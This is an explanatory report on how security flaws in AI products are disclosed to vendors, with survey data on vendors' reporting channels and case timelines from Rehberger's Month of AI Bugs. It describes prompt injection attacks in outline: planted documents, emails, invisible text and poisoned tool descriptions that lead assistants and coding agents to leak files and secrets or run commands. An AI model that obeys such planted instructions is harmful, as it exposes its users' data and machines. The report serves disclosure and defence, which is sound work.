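# Reporting security flaws in AI products: how disclosure works with young companies and why reports go unanswered

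## How a security flaw is reported and repaired

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual procedure for telling a company about a security flaw in its product. The person or firm that discovered the flaw (the finder) reports it privately to the company or project that makes the product (the vendor). The vendor then has time to repair the flaw before the two make it public on an agreed date. Until then, customers are exposed without knowing it. People in the field have argued for more than 25 years over how long this period should last and who may end it.

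The procedure depends on the vendor having an address for reports and somebody who reads them. Some AI companies have neither. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of AI vendors' rules for reporting flaws, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) suggest this is likely because many of these vendors are young and put growth ahead of security processes. Flaws in AI products can also be hard to reproduce and fix, because a system may misbehave on one attempt and not on the next, and there may be no line of code to correct.

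### One report from start to finish

An invented case shows the procedure working as intended. A start-up with thirty employees sells a desktop assistant that reads a user's documents and answers questions about them, using a language model rented from a larger company. A finder discovers that text planted in a shared document can make the assistant send the contents of the user's other files to a stranger. In this kind of attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, the system treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

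| Date in 2026 | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 0 | The finder looks up the vendor's security address and sends a private report |
| 4 March | 2 | An engineer acknowledges it |
| 10 March | 8 | Triage ends: the engineer has reproduced the leak in 6 of 20 attempts and rates it serious |
| 11 March | 9 | Vendor and finder agree to publish on 14 April |
| 1 April | 30 | The vendor sends the finder a trial repair |
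| 3 April | 32 | The finder confirms that it works |
| 7 April | 36 | The vendor reserves a CVE number |
| 14 April | 43 | The vendor releases the repair, an advisory and the CVE record, and the finder publishes an account |

The dates follow published advice where there is any. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) gives the example of a first reply within two or three business days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guide with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The whole timeline also fits within the 45 days allowed by CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, mediates between finders and vendors.

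Before reporting a flaw, the finder has to know the limits on testing. CISA and its partners want vendors to permit a wide range of testing but to restrict finders to the minimum needed to confirm a flaw. Vendors may forbid copying or deleting data, or attacks that knock a service offline. In return, the agencies want vendors to offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow the rules. The report should contain a summary, an estimate of the harm and a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the flaw is real).

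Triage is the first reading of the report. Whoever does it decides whether the flaw exists, how serious it is and who must act. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* treats checking a report and ranking it as separate jobs, because a vendor rarely has enough staff to deal with every valid report on the day it arrives. Some reports omit details needed to reproduce the problem, and others describe something the vendor already knows about. A finder who hears nothing for two weeks cannot tell whether the report is waiting in a queue or has been deleted, so CISA also asks for regular progress updates.

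Repair can mean new code, a changed setting or an added control. It helps if the vendor sends the repair to the finder before release, because the finder knows how the flaw behaves and can check whether it is gone. Developers should also search the product for other examples of the same mistake. Some vendors release a "silent fix", a repair that the release notes don't mention. CERT/CC objects that customers are far less likely to install an update if nobody has told them what it is for, and CISA repeats this objection.

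An advisory is a public notice that names the affected versions, the cause, the severity, the remedy and any known attacks, and credits the finder if the finder agrees. It should be readable without a login or payment. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a shorter public entry with a unique number, so that customers, scanning tools and government agencies can all identify the flaw in the same way. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers. A vendor can apply to become one, and CISA regards vendors as best placed to number flaws in their own products. If no affected vendor is an authority, or one declines to issue a number, CERT/CC will assign one in the cases it coordinates. In other cases, the finder can apply to the CVE Program directly.

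Publication on 14 April does not protect users until they install the new version. CERT/CC counts deployment as a separate phase.

### The two standards and what they require

Two international standards cover how vendors handle security flaws. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), usually known by its number, 29147, covers how to receive reports from outside the company and publish remedies. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), number 30111, covers the vendor's internal work, from investigation and triage to repair.

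The first standard requires little of a vendor's public policy. INCITS's *Vulnerability disclosure* (2019), the identical American edition, lists one required policy element, a preferred way of making contact. Scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw for which the vendor accepts reports, is only recommended, while legal considerations and a timeline for disclosure are optional. A vendor could apparently meet that clause by publishing an email address, without telling a finder whether it might sue or when the flaw would be disclosed. CISA's 2026 guide is more demanding on both points. ISO/IEC confirmed the standard's 2018 text in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

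ISO/IEC 30111 mostly assigns responsibilities. Senior managers should provide the resources and give named people the authority to act. A product security incident response team should run a single entry point for reports, keep a list of contacts for each product and pass each report to the people who can repair the flaw. An internal policy should set a target schedule for repairs and guard against leaks. In a company of thirty, the team may well be one engineer with another job, so following the standard's advice on assigning roles mainly means having someone cover for that engineer's absences.

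Both standards are voluntary, although the EU Cyber Resilience Act makes a disclosure policy compulsory for suppliers operating in the Union.

### Where a finder can send a report

The quickest place to look for a reporting address is security.txt, a file at a standard location on a vendor's website. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Foudil and Shafranovich, defines its format and was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9116 in 2022. The file must give a means of contact, such as an email address, phone number or web page, and an expiry date, preferably less than a year ahead. Optional fields list the vendor's preferred languages and link to an encryption key, its disclosure policy and a page that thanks people who reported past flaws.

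The file does not give permission to test anything. Foudil and Shafranovich warn that having no file may be better than having an outdated one, because an old address can send details of an unrepaired flaw to the wrong person. They also expect the file to attract spam and automated scanner reports that the senders haven't read, so a vendor that publishes one needs someone to sort the messages.

Without such a file, most finders try **email**, usually an address beginning "security@". The finder needs no account and keeps a dated copy. But the address doesn't show the vendor's rules, and the mailbox may go unread. General addresses for support or sales are worse. Pen Test Partners, a firm that sells security testing, says reports sent there reach customer-service staff who don't understand them or know where to send them, and calls this "the most common screw-up by far". CISA advises vendors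 to keep flaw reports out of support channels, but ISO/IEC lets the support division take reports from customers with a valid support contract, provided that it has training and works closely with the security team.

A web form can ask the finder for the details the company needs to triage the report. But if the form sends no receipt, the finder can't show later that they submitted a report.

**Bounty platforms** such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd host reporting programmes for many vendors. The finder gets a tracked case and perhaps a payment, but is bound by the programme's scope and its terms on publication. A triager may reject a real flaw because the affected product is out of scope. HackerOne sorts programmes into three levels by their publication terms. In "Standard" programmes, the vendor and finder coordinate publication once the case is fixed or closed. "Limited" programmes may add conditions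 that HackerOne has approved. "Undeclared" programmes claim no standard process, so the finder has to check each programme's terms.

For open-source software, GitHub has a private reporting feature that opens a confidential thread with a project's maintainers, but only if they have turned it on. If they haven't, CERT/CC's *Finding Vendor Contacts* suggests posting a public request for a secure way to get in touch, without describing the flaw.

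An outside coordinator such as CERT/CC can take over the search for someone at the vendor who will answer. CERT/CC typically responds within 24 to 48 hours, but it turns many requests away. It generally declines low-severity flaws, reports without strong evidence, and requests only for a CVE number. It often declines software with very few users, and it sometimes refuses good reports because it lacks staff. The rule on user numbers most affects people reporting flaws to small, new companies, which are also the vendors least likely to have a working contact address.

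**Personal contact with staff** often works when the formal routes have failed. CERT/CC's list of ways to reach a vendor includes social media, telephone calls, letters to executives and, rarely, a fax. An employee who knows the product can pass a report to the right person. Success depends on whom the finder knows, and the employee may have no authority to order a repair.

The press can get an executive's attention within hours, but reporters cannot repair the flaw, and each person who learns of it makes a leak more likely. Pen Test Partners describes how finders end up involving the press without planning to, when security journalists notice their complaints on social media that nobody will answer.

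What a finder can expect from a vendor depends on the kind of programme it runs. Piao and colleagues sort vendors' documents into three groups: bug bounties, which pay for valid reports; vulnerability disclosure policies, which set out scope and rules but offer no payment; and bare security contacts, which give an address and a few lines of text. Some bounties are private, and only invited finders can see their scope or take part. An uninvited person with a serious flaw to report may be no better off than if the programme did not exist. On HackerOne, a report disclosed in a private programme is visible only to that programme's members, so customers learn nothing from it.

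### Full disclosure and its rival

The main alternative to this procedure is full disclosure, publishing the details of a flaw whether or not the vendor has repaired it. In the 1990s, finders frustrated with vendors that did not act on reports began posting flaws to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. CERT/CC moved some way towards this approach in 2000. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, reported that from about 20 November the centre would publish all new reports within 45 days, with or without a patch, apart from exceptional cases, a rule it still follows.

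CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* fairly presents the case for full disclosure. Customers learn how serious the problem is and can defend themselves, press the vendor for a repair or switch to another product. Other researchers can reproduce the finding, which a partial account may not allow. Some open-source projects handle their own flaws in public for much the same reason, so that as many people as possible can review the proposed repair.

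The argument against publishing a flaw without a remedy is that it helps attackers until the flaw is fixed, while most customers can do little with the details. CERT/CC adds that a 45-day limit is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that a shorter one would not realistically speed up repairs. It also rejects open-ended secrecy, because finders who see no prospect of publication often feel they have no choice but to go public to make the vendor act.

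Much of the disagreement arises because it is hard to know, in any given case, whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway and whether the vendor would have repaired it without pressure. CERT/CC concedes that data on the results of keeping flaws secret are scarce, since the flaws are hidden. AI is making it more likely that attackers would find a flaw on their own. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who argues that AI models now find exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed and scale and that repair has to catch up. If a second person with a capable model can find the same flaw next week, a long embargo (the period in which finder and vendor keep a flaw secret) protects customers less than it used to.

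Coordinated disclosure is now largely the official norm. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software* recommends it for most open-source projects, and finders who practise it set their own deadlines, such as the 120 days in VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. But it requires the vendor to take part. When a finder cannot reach the vendor after reasonable attempts, CERT/CC accepts that the finder may publish alone. It advises releasing enough information for users to protect themselves, but withholding a working demonstration. It also observes that hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after publication.

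### Why AI flaws are harder to triage

With most software, a triager repeats what the finder did and sees the same result. A language model generates text from learned probabilities, so the same document may cause a leak on one run and not on the next. In the invented case, the engineer saw the leak in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30 per cent. At that rate, a triager who tried twice would have about an even chance of seeing no leak (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and could close a valid report in good faith. A useful report on such a flaw therefore needs a success rate as well as a demonstration.

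Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 48 vendors that mention AI flaws and collected their reasons for excluding some of these flaws. Five vendors, including Meta, cited a lack of reproducibility. Objections to calling the behaviour a flaw at all were more common, with eight vendors seeing too little demonstrable impact and seven considering the behaviour expected for a model.

Those refusals reflect an unresolved disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability. Some argue that AI flaws are a new kind of flaw and need their own policies, because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data. Others argue that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability however it works. Under the second view, a triager can check whether the files left the machine, which would settle the invented case at once. This approach helps much less when a chatbot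 gives false or abusive answers, because no data has leaked and no account has been taken over. Amazon's policy treats some of these problems as matters of responsible use with "no clear application security impact".

An engineer can repair a faulty line of code by rewriting it, but a model's behaviour comes from training, and further training may make a bad response rarer without eliminating it. OpenAI excludes some issues because they "cannot be fixed directly". Google similarly excludes jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, because full mitigation may be infeasible. A vendor can often add a safeguard outside the model. The start-up in the invented case makes its assistant ask the user before sending anything to an outside address. The model still follows planted text as often as before, and a user who clicks "allow" out of habit is still at risk, so the triager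 has to decide how much reduction in risk counts as a repair.

It is also unclear whose triager that should be. The company that trained the model can argue that the start-up gave the model access to private files. The start-up can answer that a better model would have ignored the planted text, and either may blame the user who opened the document and approved the request. Software built from several firms' parts has long caused this problem, and CERT/CC notes that the firms involved often work at different speeds. Piao and colleagues cite Boucher and co-workers, who had earlier reported a single weakness to the makers of several commercial language systems. They received little response, and most of the makers did not fix the weakness at the time. In the invented case, the start-up's advisory reaches its own customers. Other applications that rent the same model may have the same weakness,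 and their makers will hear of it only if the finder, the model's maker or a coordinator tells them.

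## How many AI companies have a way to receive reports

More than a third of 264 AI vendors had no public channel for security reports, according to a study that Piao and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They looked at what vendors publish, which is easier to measure than how vendors respond to reports. There is less evidence on responses, and it comes mainly from a security company that contacted well-known AI start-ups in 2025 and from research teams that each reported a flaw to many vendors.

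### The count of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues built their sample from the product lists of Gartner, a market research company whose clients use the lists to decide what to buy. They used nine categories, including foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies build on), code assistants and data science platforms. They counted each company once, so they classed a company that trains foundation models and also sells a code assistant as a model provider. They excluded businesses that only put a chatbot on their website and businesses that sell advice about AI.

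For each company, the researchers searched a collection of security.txt files, three bounty platforms (HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr) and the web, then checked the company's own site. They found a bug bounty at 40 per cent of companies, including ten with private programmes, and a disclosure policy without payment at 16 per cent. Another 21 companies (8 per cent) gave only a security contact. The researchers found no channel at the other 96 (36 per cent). Some of these may have a contact that the search missed, but someone with a flaw to report would probably miss it too.

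About a quarter of the 96 companies had a security statement or a "trust centre", a page that describes the company's security and privacy practices. These pages may reassure customers, but they don't provide a contact for reporting security flaws.

Gartner's lists cover the largest vendors, such as OpenAI, Google and Apple, along with much younger companies. Piao and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for small vendors that build simpler products on off-the-shelf AI. A company like the thirty-person start-up in the invented case is probably less likely to have a reporting channel than the average vendor on those lists.

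It is hard to say whether 64 per cent of AI vendors having some channel is low. Piao and colleagues compare it with a market-research estimate that 72 per cent of Fortune 100 companies run a bug bounty. But the AI figure includes vendors that offer only an email address, and the Fortune 100 figure excludes such companies. If only bounties are counted, the AI figure falls to 40 per cent, and the gap is 32 percentage points rather than 8. The paper gives no figure for Fortune 100 companies with a channel of any kind.

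*Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) is a closer match. The researchers looked for any reporting channel at the 40 companies in Germany's DAX stock index. In spring 2023, half of them had a disclosure programme or a security.txt file. By January 2025, 37 did. These are big, established companies that expect EU rules to require a channel, so they set a high standard for a start-up. Still, the change was quick, and some of it was cheap, since seven of the 17 companies that gained a channel added only a security.txt file.

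In 2023, Neef and colleagues sent a questionnaire to company security teams, using ten published addresses and guessing "security@" for another 26. Four of the ten published addresses produced a completed questionnaire. None of the 26 guesses did, and 12 bounced. A questionnaire is easier to ignore than a flaw report, but a finder who guessed those 12 addresses would have had a flaw report bounce too.

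### What the policies promise

To compare the 168 documents, Piao and colleagues sorted the text under 15 headings, such as scope, payment and response times, most of them taken from earlier research on bounty rules. As they read, they identified 48 vendors, or 18 per cent of the sample, that mention AI flaws or AI products. They then used a keyword search to find the relevant passages in those vendors' policies, divided them into 422 units and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 units, and their agreement was strong (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One researcher labelled the rest.

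Vendors whose policies mention AI generally make more commitments to finders. Of the policies that mention AI, 65 per cent give a response time and 67 per cent offer safe harbour, compared with 31 and 18 per cent of those that don't. Some of the response times are of little use to finders. One vendor commits to responding within 90 days, and another "as soon as possible".

Those percentages exclude vendors with no document at all. Applying them to the 120 policies that don't mention AI and the 48 that do gives about 68 vendors with a stated response time and about 54 with safe harbour. That is roughly one in four and one in five of the 264 vendors, respectively.

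Mentioning AI probably does not cause the difference. Companies with experienced security teams tend to write fuller policies and are also likely to update them for AI. A finder might reasonably treat a clear passage on AI flaws as a sign that somebody maintains the policy, but it is weaker evidence that anyone reads the mailbox.

### Three profiles

Piao and colleagues then sorted all 264 vendors by their approach to AI flaws.

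**Proactive vendors (46)** address AI flaws and give finders some way to report them. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Hugging Face, invite such reports and explain which ones they want. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or AI flaws to an existing list with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, use a separate form or address for reports about model behaviour and pay nothing for them. A company that encourages reports may still restrict who can join its programme. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting for AI, describes Anthropic's model-safety bounty as invitation-only, citing the company's 2024 announcement.

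**Silent vendors (115)** have a reporting channel but no rules on AI, so someone who finds a prompt injection cannot tell in advance whether it counts. Of these vendors, 49 use bounty platforms whose submission forms now include categories for language-model flaws, so the finder can at least file a report. Silent vendors may still fix such flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy does not mention AI.

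**Restrictive vendors (103)** are mostly the 96 companies with no reporting channel. Only seven have a policy that refuses AI reports. Tripadvisor, for example, declares attacks on its AI systems ineligible, while the digital bank Nubank calls its exclusion temporary. The label "restrictive" is therefore a little misleading, because many of these companies may never have considered whether to accept AI reports.

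The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53 vendors whose policies address AI, but the paper gives 48 elsewhere. This discrepancy is too small to affect the general picture.

The share of companies with no reporting channel varies widely by type of product. Only 8 per cent of model providers had no channel, and 48 per cent mentioned AI flaws. Of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68 per cent had no channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find these platforms harder to reach and attack than a chatbot on the open internet. That could explain why the platforms receive fewer reports, though it would not help someone who has a flaw to report.

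The gap between model providers and other AI companies matters because many applications run on another company's model. Someone who finds a flaw in a small company's assistant may get an answer more easily from the model's provider, if they can find out which model the assistant uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports or name the AI services they depend on and link to those companies' policies.

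### Which AI flaws vendors accept

The 48 policies differ sharply on which flaws are in scope. The table shows how many times policies place each kind of flaw in or out of scope. The shares come from those counts because the percentages in the paper's text are inconsistent in places. For example, it gives the acceptance rate for hallucination as both 17 and 14 per cent.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted |
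|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71 per cent acceptance rate for prompt injection represents only ten policies that name it as eligible, in a sample of 264 vendors. The other vendors may accept it under general rules or reject it, and a finder can learn which only by sending a report.

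Vendors most readily accept flaws that their policies describe by the damage done, such as one customer reading another's data, and least often accept those described by the model's behaviour. They reject some flaws because the behaviour is expected, has little demonstrable impact, cannot be reproduced or has no direct fix. Four vendors judge the risk low enough to tolerate. GitHub describes one such case as a "security/usability trade-off".

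Google's explanation for excluding jailbreaks is more persuasive than most. Google points out that a jailbreak, in which a user talks a chatbot out of its safety rules, affects only that user's own session. In a prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker and the victim are usually different people. The argument is weaker when the chatbot's answer could help the user harm someone else, which is one reason Anthropic has run a bounty for jailbreaks that work across many topics.

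Five of the nine most welcoming vendors make exceptions to their exclusions when the finder can demonstrate harm, and Priceline reviews AI reports case by case. Most bounties with public prices for AI flaws pay at least as much for them as for other flaws of equal severity. Of the 33 such bounties, 20 pay the same, nine generally pay more and four pay less.

### Policies, incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the problems that AI products cause. They took incidents up to the end of 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and linked 320 of them to vendors in their sample. Of these incidents, 26 per cent involved discrimination and toxic content, and another 15 per cent involved misinformation. Only 5 per cent of vendors accept reports about such content.

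The mismatch is real, but it may be smaller than it looks because the database depends heavily on press coverage and public submissions. A chatbot that insults a customer makes a good story, but a data leak that a company quietly repairs may never appear in the database. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track problems such as offensive answers through separate safety channels and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. They do not conclude that bounties should pay for such answers.

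The comparison with research used 260 papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. In some areas, policies followed the research by years. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. Asana, a project-management software company, said in 2020 that it would consider reports of it, long before ChatGPT made the problem widely known.

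The earliest mention of AI in any of the policies was an exclusion that Tripadvisor added in December 2018. Changes remained rare until 2023 and then multiplied, and at least twenty companies revised their rules on AI in 2024. A late change does not prove that a company ignored the problem, because one whose policy already covered the theft of confidential data might have accepted a report of a stolen model without revising it.

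The study runs to August 2025, so some of these policies have probably changed since. Even an up-to-date review of the policies would not show whether vendors follow them. If a vendor promises to reply within five days, a researcher has to send a report to find out whether it does.

### Who replies

Wiz, a cloud security company, sent such reports in 2025. It searched GitHub, where many companies store their code, for passwords and access keys that companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI businesses, had exposed by mistake. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, found confirmed leaks at 65 per cent of them. SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* clarifies that this percentage covers only companies with a presence on GitHub, which excludes a few of the 50.

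Wiz searched places an ordinary scan would miss, including old versions of code, deleted copies and the personal accounts of employees and contributors. It also looked for types of key that many scanners do not recognise. One company, which had 14 listed members and no public code of its own, had still leaked a secret. A key leaked at another company, which Wiz did not have permission to name, gave access to about a thousand private models.

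Almost half of Wiz's notifications either never reached the company or got no reply. Wiz blames this on companies that had no disclosure channel and on others that had one but didn't answer. It praises two companies for fixing their leaks promptly. LangChain, whose software helps developers build applications on language models, had exposed keys that gave access to its own monitoring platform and could reveal the organisation's members. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had left a key to its own service in a plain text file.

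The reply figure is useful but rough. Wiz does not say how many notifications it sent, and it combines messages that never arrived with messages that somebody received and ignored. A published address would fix the first problem but do little for the second. Wiz also sells products that look for leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI companies leak them. It does not name the companies that failed to answer, which spares them embarrassment but means nobody can ask for their side.

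A later paper, *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025, revised 2026), covers a wider range of vendors. It describes prompt injection against AI assistants that manage email. Text planted in a message could make an assistant forward private mail, send fraudulent messages or delete the user's email. The researchers hijacked all 63 applications they tested. They notified the makers of those applications and of four frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build such assistants.

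About a third of the makers (22 of 67) acknowledged the problem, including all four framework makers and 18 of the 63 application makers (29 per cent). The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, but the flaws they covered had not been fixed when the paper appeared, so the researchers withheld the numbers and the vendors' names.

This may not be a reliable measure of companies, because the researchers found the applications by searching GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Some of the "vendors" may be volunteers with no security staff and no obligation to maintain anything. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* describes the reports without a CVE number as under review or in repair, so some of the 45 vendors that had not acknowledged the flaw may only have been slow to respond.

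Some larger companies did not respond either. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a flaw that lets someone watching a user's encrypted traffic infer the topic of a chatbot conversation. The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to make changes, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups.

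The share of providers that made repairs is unclear. The researchers report notifying 28 providers, which would make the rate four in 28. But 28 is also the number of models they tested, which came from only 11 hosting companies. If the researchers confused the two, the rate would be four in 11. They also do not say how many providers refused and how many did not reply.

AI companies may not be unusual in how they respond to reports. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how language models have changed the search for security flaws, compares programmes that report flaws in all kinds of software. Outside maintainers fixed between 5 and 26 per cent of the flaws that finders reported in bulk, compared with between 58 and 94 per cent when finders sent fewer, carefully selected reports. The programmes differ in the age and severity of the flaws they report, so how the reports were sent cannot explain the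 whole gap. Even so, a team that writes to 67 vendors at once cannot follow up each case as closely as a finder with a single report, which may explain some of its unanswered reports.

eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security firm Black Kite found that 34.2 per cent of 18,160 AI companies had critical unpatched flaws. This figure does not measure how many companies have a way to receive reports. A company may have such a flaw because it ignored a warning, because nobody sent one, or because it has been slow to install another vendor's update.

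Even a vendor that replies may refuse to act. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) examines software for building AI agents, systems that use outside tools to carry out tasks. An attacker who supplies a tool can hide instructions to the model in the tool's description. The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass tool descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft answered that an attacker would already have to control the server that supplies the tool, and that its documentation describes those servers as trusted. The German company deepset expects its users to vet outside servers as they would any other service.

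The vendors' argument is reasonable, since a user who connects an agent to a hostile server has made a mistake that the framework did not cause. The researchers reply that this leaves nobody responsible. The rules for connecting agents to tools leave security to whoever implements them, and the only defence that worked in their tests was the model's own training. Its effectiveness varied widely, with 0.4 per cent of attacks succeeding against the most resistant of 18 models and 49.7 per cent against the least resistant.

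LangChain appears in three of these studies. It fixed its leaked keys quickly and acknowledged the email flaw, but it rejected both reports about tools because it considered the behaviour correct.

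## One researcher's reports to the makers of AI agents, 2025

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published the Month of AI Bugs, a series of 29 posts about AI agents, on his blog, Embrace The Red. Most of the posts concern coding agents, which read a developer's files, write code and run commands, and most of the attacks use prompt injection. Rehberger had first reported the flaws privately, in some cases months earlier. He sent similar reports to many vendors and followed up when they stopped replying, so the series allows a rough comparison of how vendors respond to the same researcher.

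Rehberger wrote in his opening post, *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (Embrace The Red, 2025), that many vendors had fixed their flaws quickly, some within days. Others had ignored his reports for months, and a few had stopped answering. To him, some vendors seemed unsure how to deal with prompt injection, which alarmed him because they kept adding riskier features.

### Ten vendors compared

The table covers 20 of the 29 posts listed in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*. Three of the four Amazon repair dates come from AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division. The other dates come from Rehberger. Dates are in 2025 unless the table gives another year, and "not stated" means his post gives no date.

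| Vendor and product | What an attacker could do | Reported | Acknowledged | Repaired | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Read a user's chat history | October 2024 | Not stated | No repair confirmed | 1 August |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Take secrets from a developer's machine | 26 May | "Quickly"; date not stated | 6 June | 11 August |
| Google, Jules | Take files from the agent's machine | 21 May | Not stated | Incomplete at publication | 13 August |
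| Google, Jules | Control the agent's machine | 1 June | A few days later | Not stated; ticket closed 13 June | 14 August |
| Google, Jules | Give orders in invisible text | 26 May | Not stated | Not repaired at publication | 15 August |
| GitHub, Copilot | Run commands on a developer's machine | 29 June | Yes; date not stated | 12 August | 12 August |
| Amazon, Q Developer | Run commands on a developer's machine | 4 July | Not stated | 17 July | 19 August |
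| Amazon, Q Developer | Take secrets from a developer's machine | 5 July | Yes; date not stated | 29 July | 18 August |
| Amazon, Q Developer | Give orders in invisible text | 5 July | Yes; date not stated | By 8 August | 20 August |
| Amazon, Kiro | Run commands on a developer's machine | 15 July | Not stated | 1 August | 26 August |
| Sourcegraph, Amp | Take secrets; give orders in invisible text | 14 June | Not stated | "Quickly"; date not stated | 16 and 17 August |
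| Sourcegraph, Amp | Run commands on a developer's machine | Early July | Not stated | Within a few days | 5 August |
| Cognition, Devin | Control the agent's machine and take secrets | 6 April | A few days later | No repair stated | 6, 7 and 8 August |
| All Hands AI, OpenHands | Control the agent's machine and take access tokens | 13 March | 30 March, after a public ticket | No repair stated | 9 and 10 August |
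| Butterfly Effect, Manus | Control the agent's machine | 1 June | Yes; date not stated | No clear commitment | 25 August |
| Cline | Take files from a developer's machine | 29 May | No triage | Not repaired at publication | 27 August |

These are one man's records, and vendors may remember some of the exchanges differently. The missing posts include several on Windsurf, another coding agent. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* recounts that Windsurf's maker acknowledged his reports and then stopped responding until he published.

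### Large firms and start-ups

Three of the five large firms (Anthropic, GitHub and Amazon) had released fixes by the day Rehberger published, and so had one of the five smaller companies (Sourcegraph). This is weak evidence that large firms are more likely to release fixes. If size made no difference, three or more of the four vendors that released fixes would be large firms about a quarter of the time (55 of 210 possible combinations).

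Sourcegraph was also as fast as any of the other companies. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes how it took a few days to stop the agent from changing its own permission settings. Anthropic took 11 days to fix its flaw, and Amazon took 13 to fix the most serious one in Amazon Q. But Sourcegraph is older than the other four small companies and had sold tools to developers for years before it made Amp, so its speed may be a poor guide to what a new company can manage.

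OpenAI is the clearest exception among the large firms. Rehberger first reported the underlying leak in April 2023, according to the timeline in his *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. That December, OpenAI restricted the web addresses ChatGPT could contact, but at first only in the web version. In October 2024 he reported ways around the restriction. Some still worked when he wrote Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, and by then the leak exposed more because ChatGPT could access a user's past conversations. In the month before publication, he asked about the fix several times and got no update, though he could see that OpenAI was changing the feature. He left the working attack text out of his post.

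Size may matter more for whether anybody reads a report. OpenHands and Cline are open-source projects with companies behind them, and Rehberger used GitHub's private reporting feature for both. Nobody at OpenHands had triaged the report after 17 days, so he opened a public ticket saying so, without the details of the flaw. Somebody then confirmed that the project would look at it. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, he cut the flaw from a conference talk on 31 March because it had not been fixed, and got no reply to further messages in June and July.

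The researcher's report to Cline went worse. Embrace The Red's *Cline* describes 35 days of inactivity, after which he opened a public ticket saying that nobody was looking at security reports. The project closed the ticket the same day, and no discussion of the flaw followed. He advised Cline to assign someone to security work because it had left other reports open too.

### A contact address and a clear scope

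Cognition's *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025), last updated in January of that year, gives an email address and lists what a report should contain. Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's April report within days. He then asked about repairs and joint publication but still had no answer after 120 days, as he wrote in Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*. He doesn't say which address he used, but Cognition had already acknowledged his report, so a missing contact cannot explain its later silence.

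The only way he could find to contact Manus was through ordinary customer support. This led to a conversation, and he sent Manus a draft of his post about a month before publishing it. Even so, Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* ends without a clear commitment from Manus to fix anything.

Amazon's reporting route was also poor, although the repair was quick. Rehberger found an email address on the project's GitHub page, and Amazon then sent him to its HackerOne programme. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* explains that Amazon's AI products were out of scope there, and adding them took a few more days. Piao and colleagues, whose study ran to August 2025, counted Amazon among the vendors that accept AI reports, so the rule may have been different for people who reported earlier.

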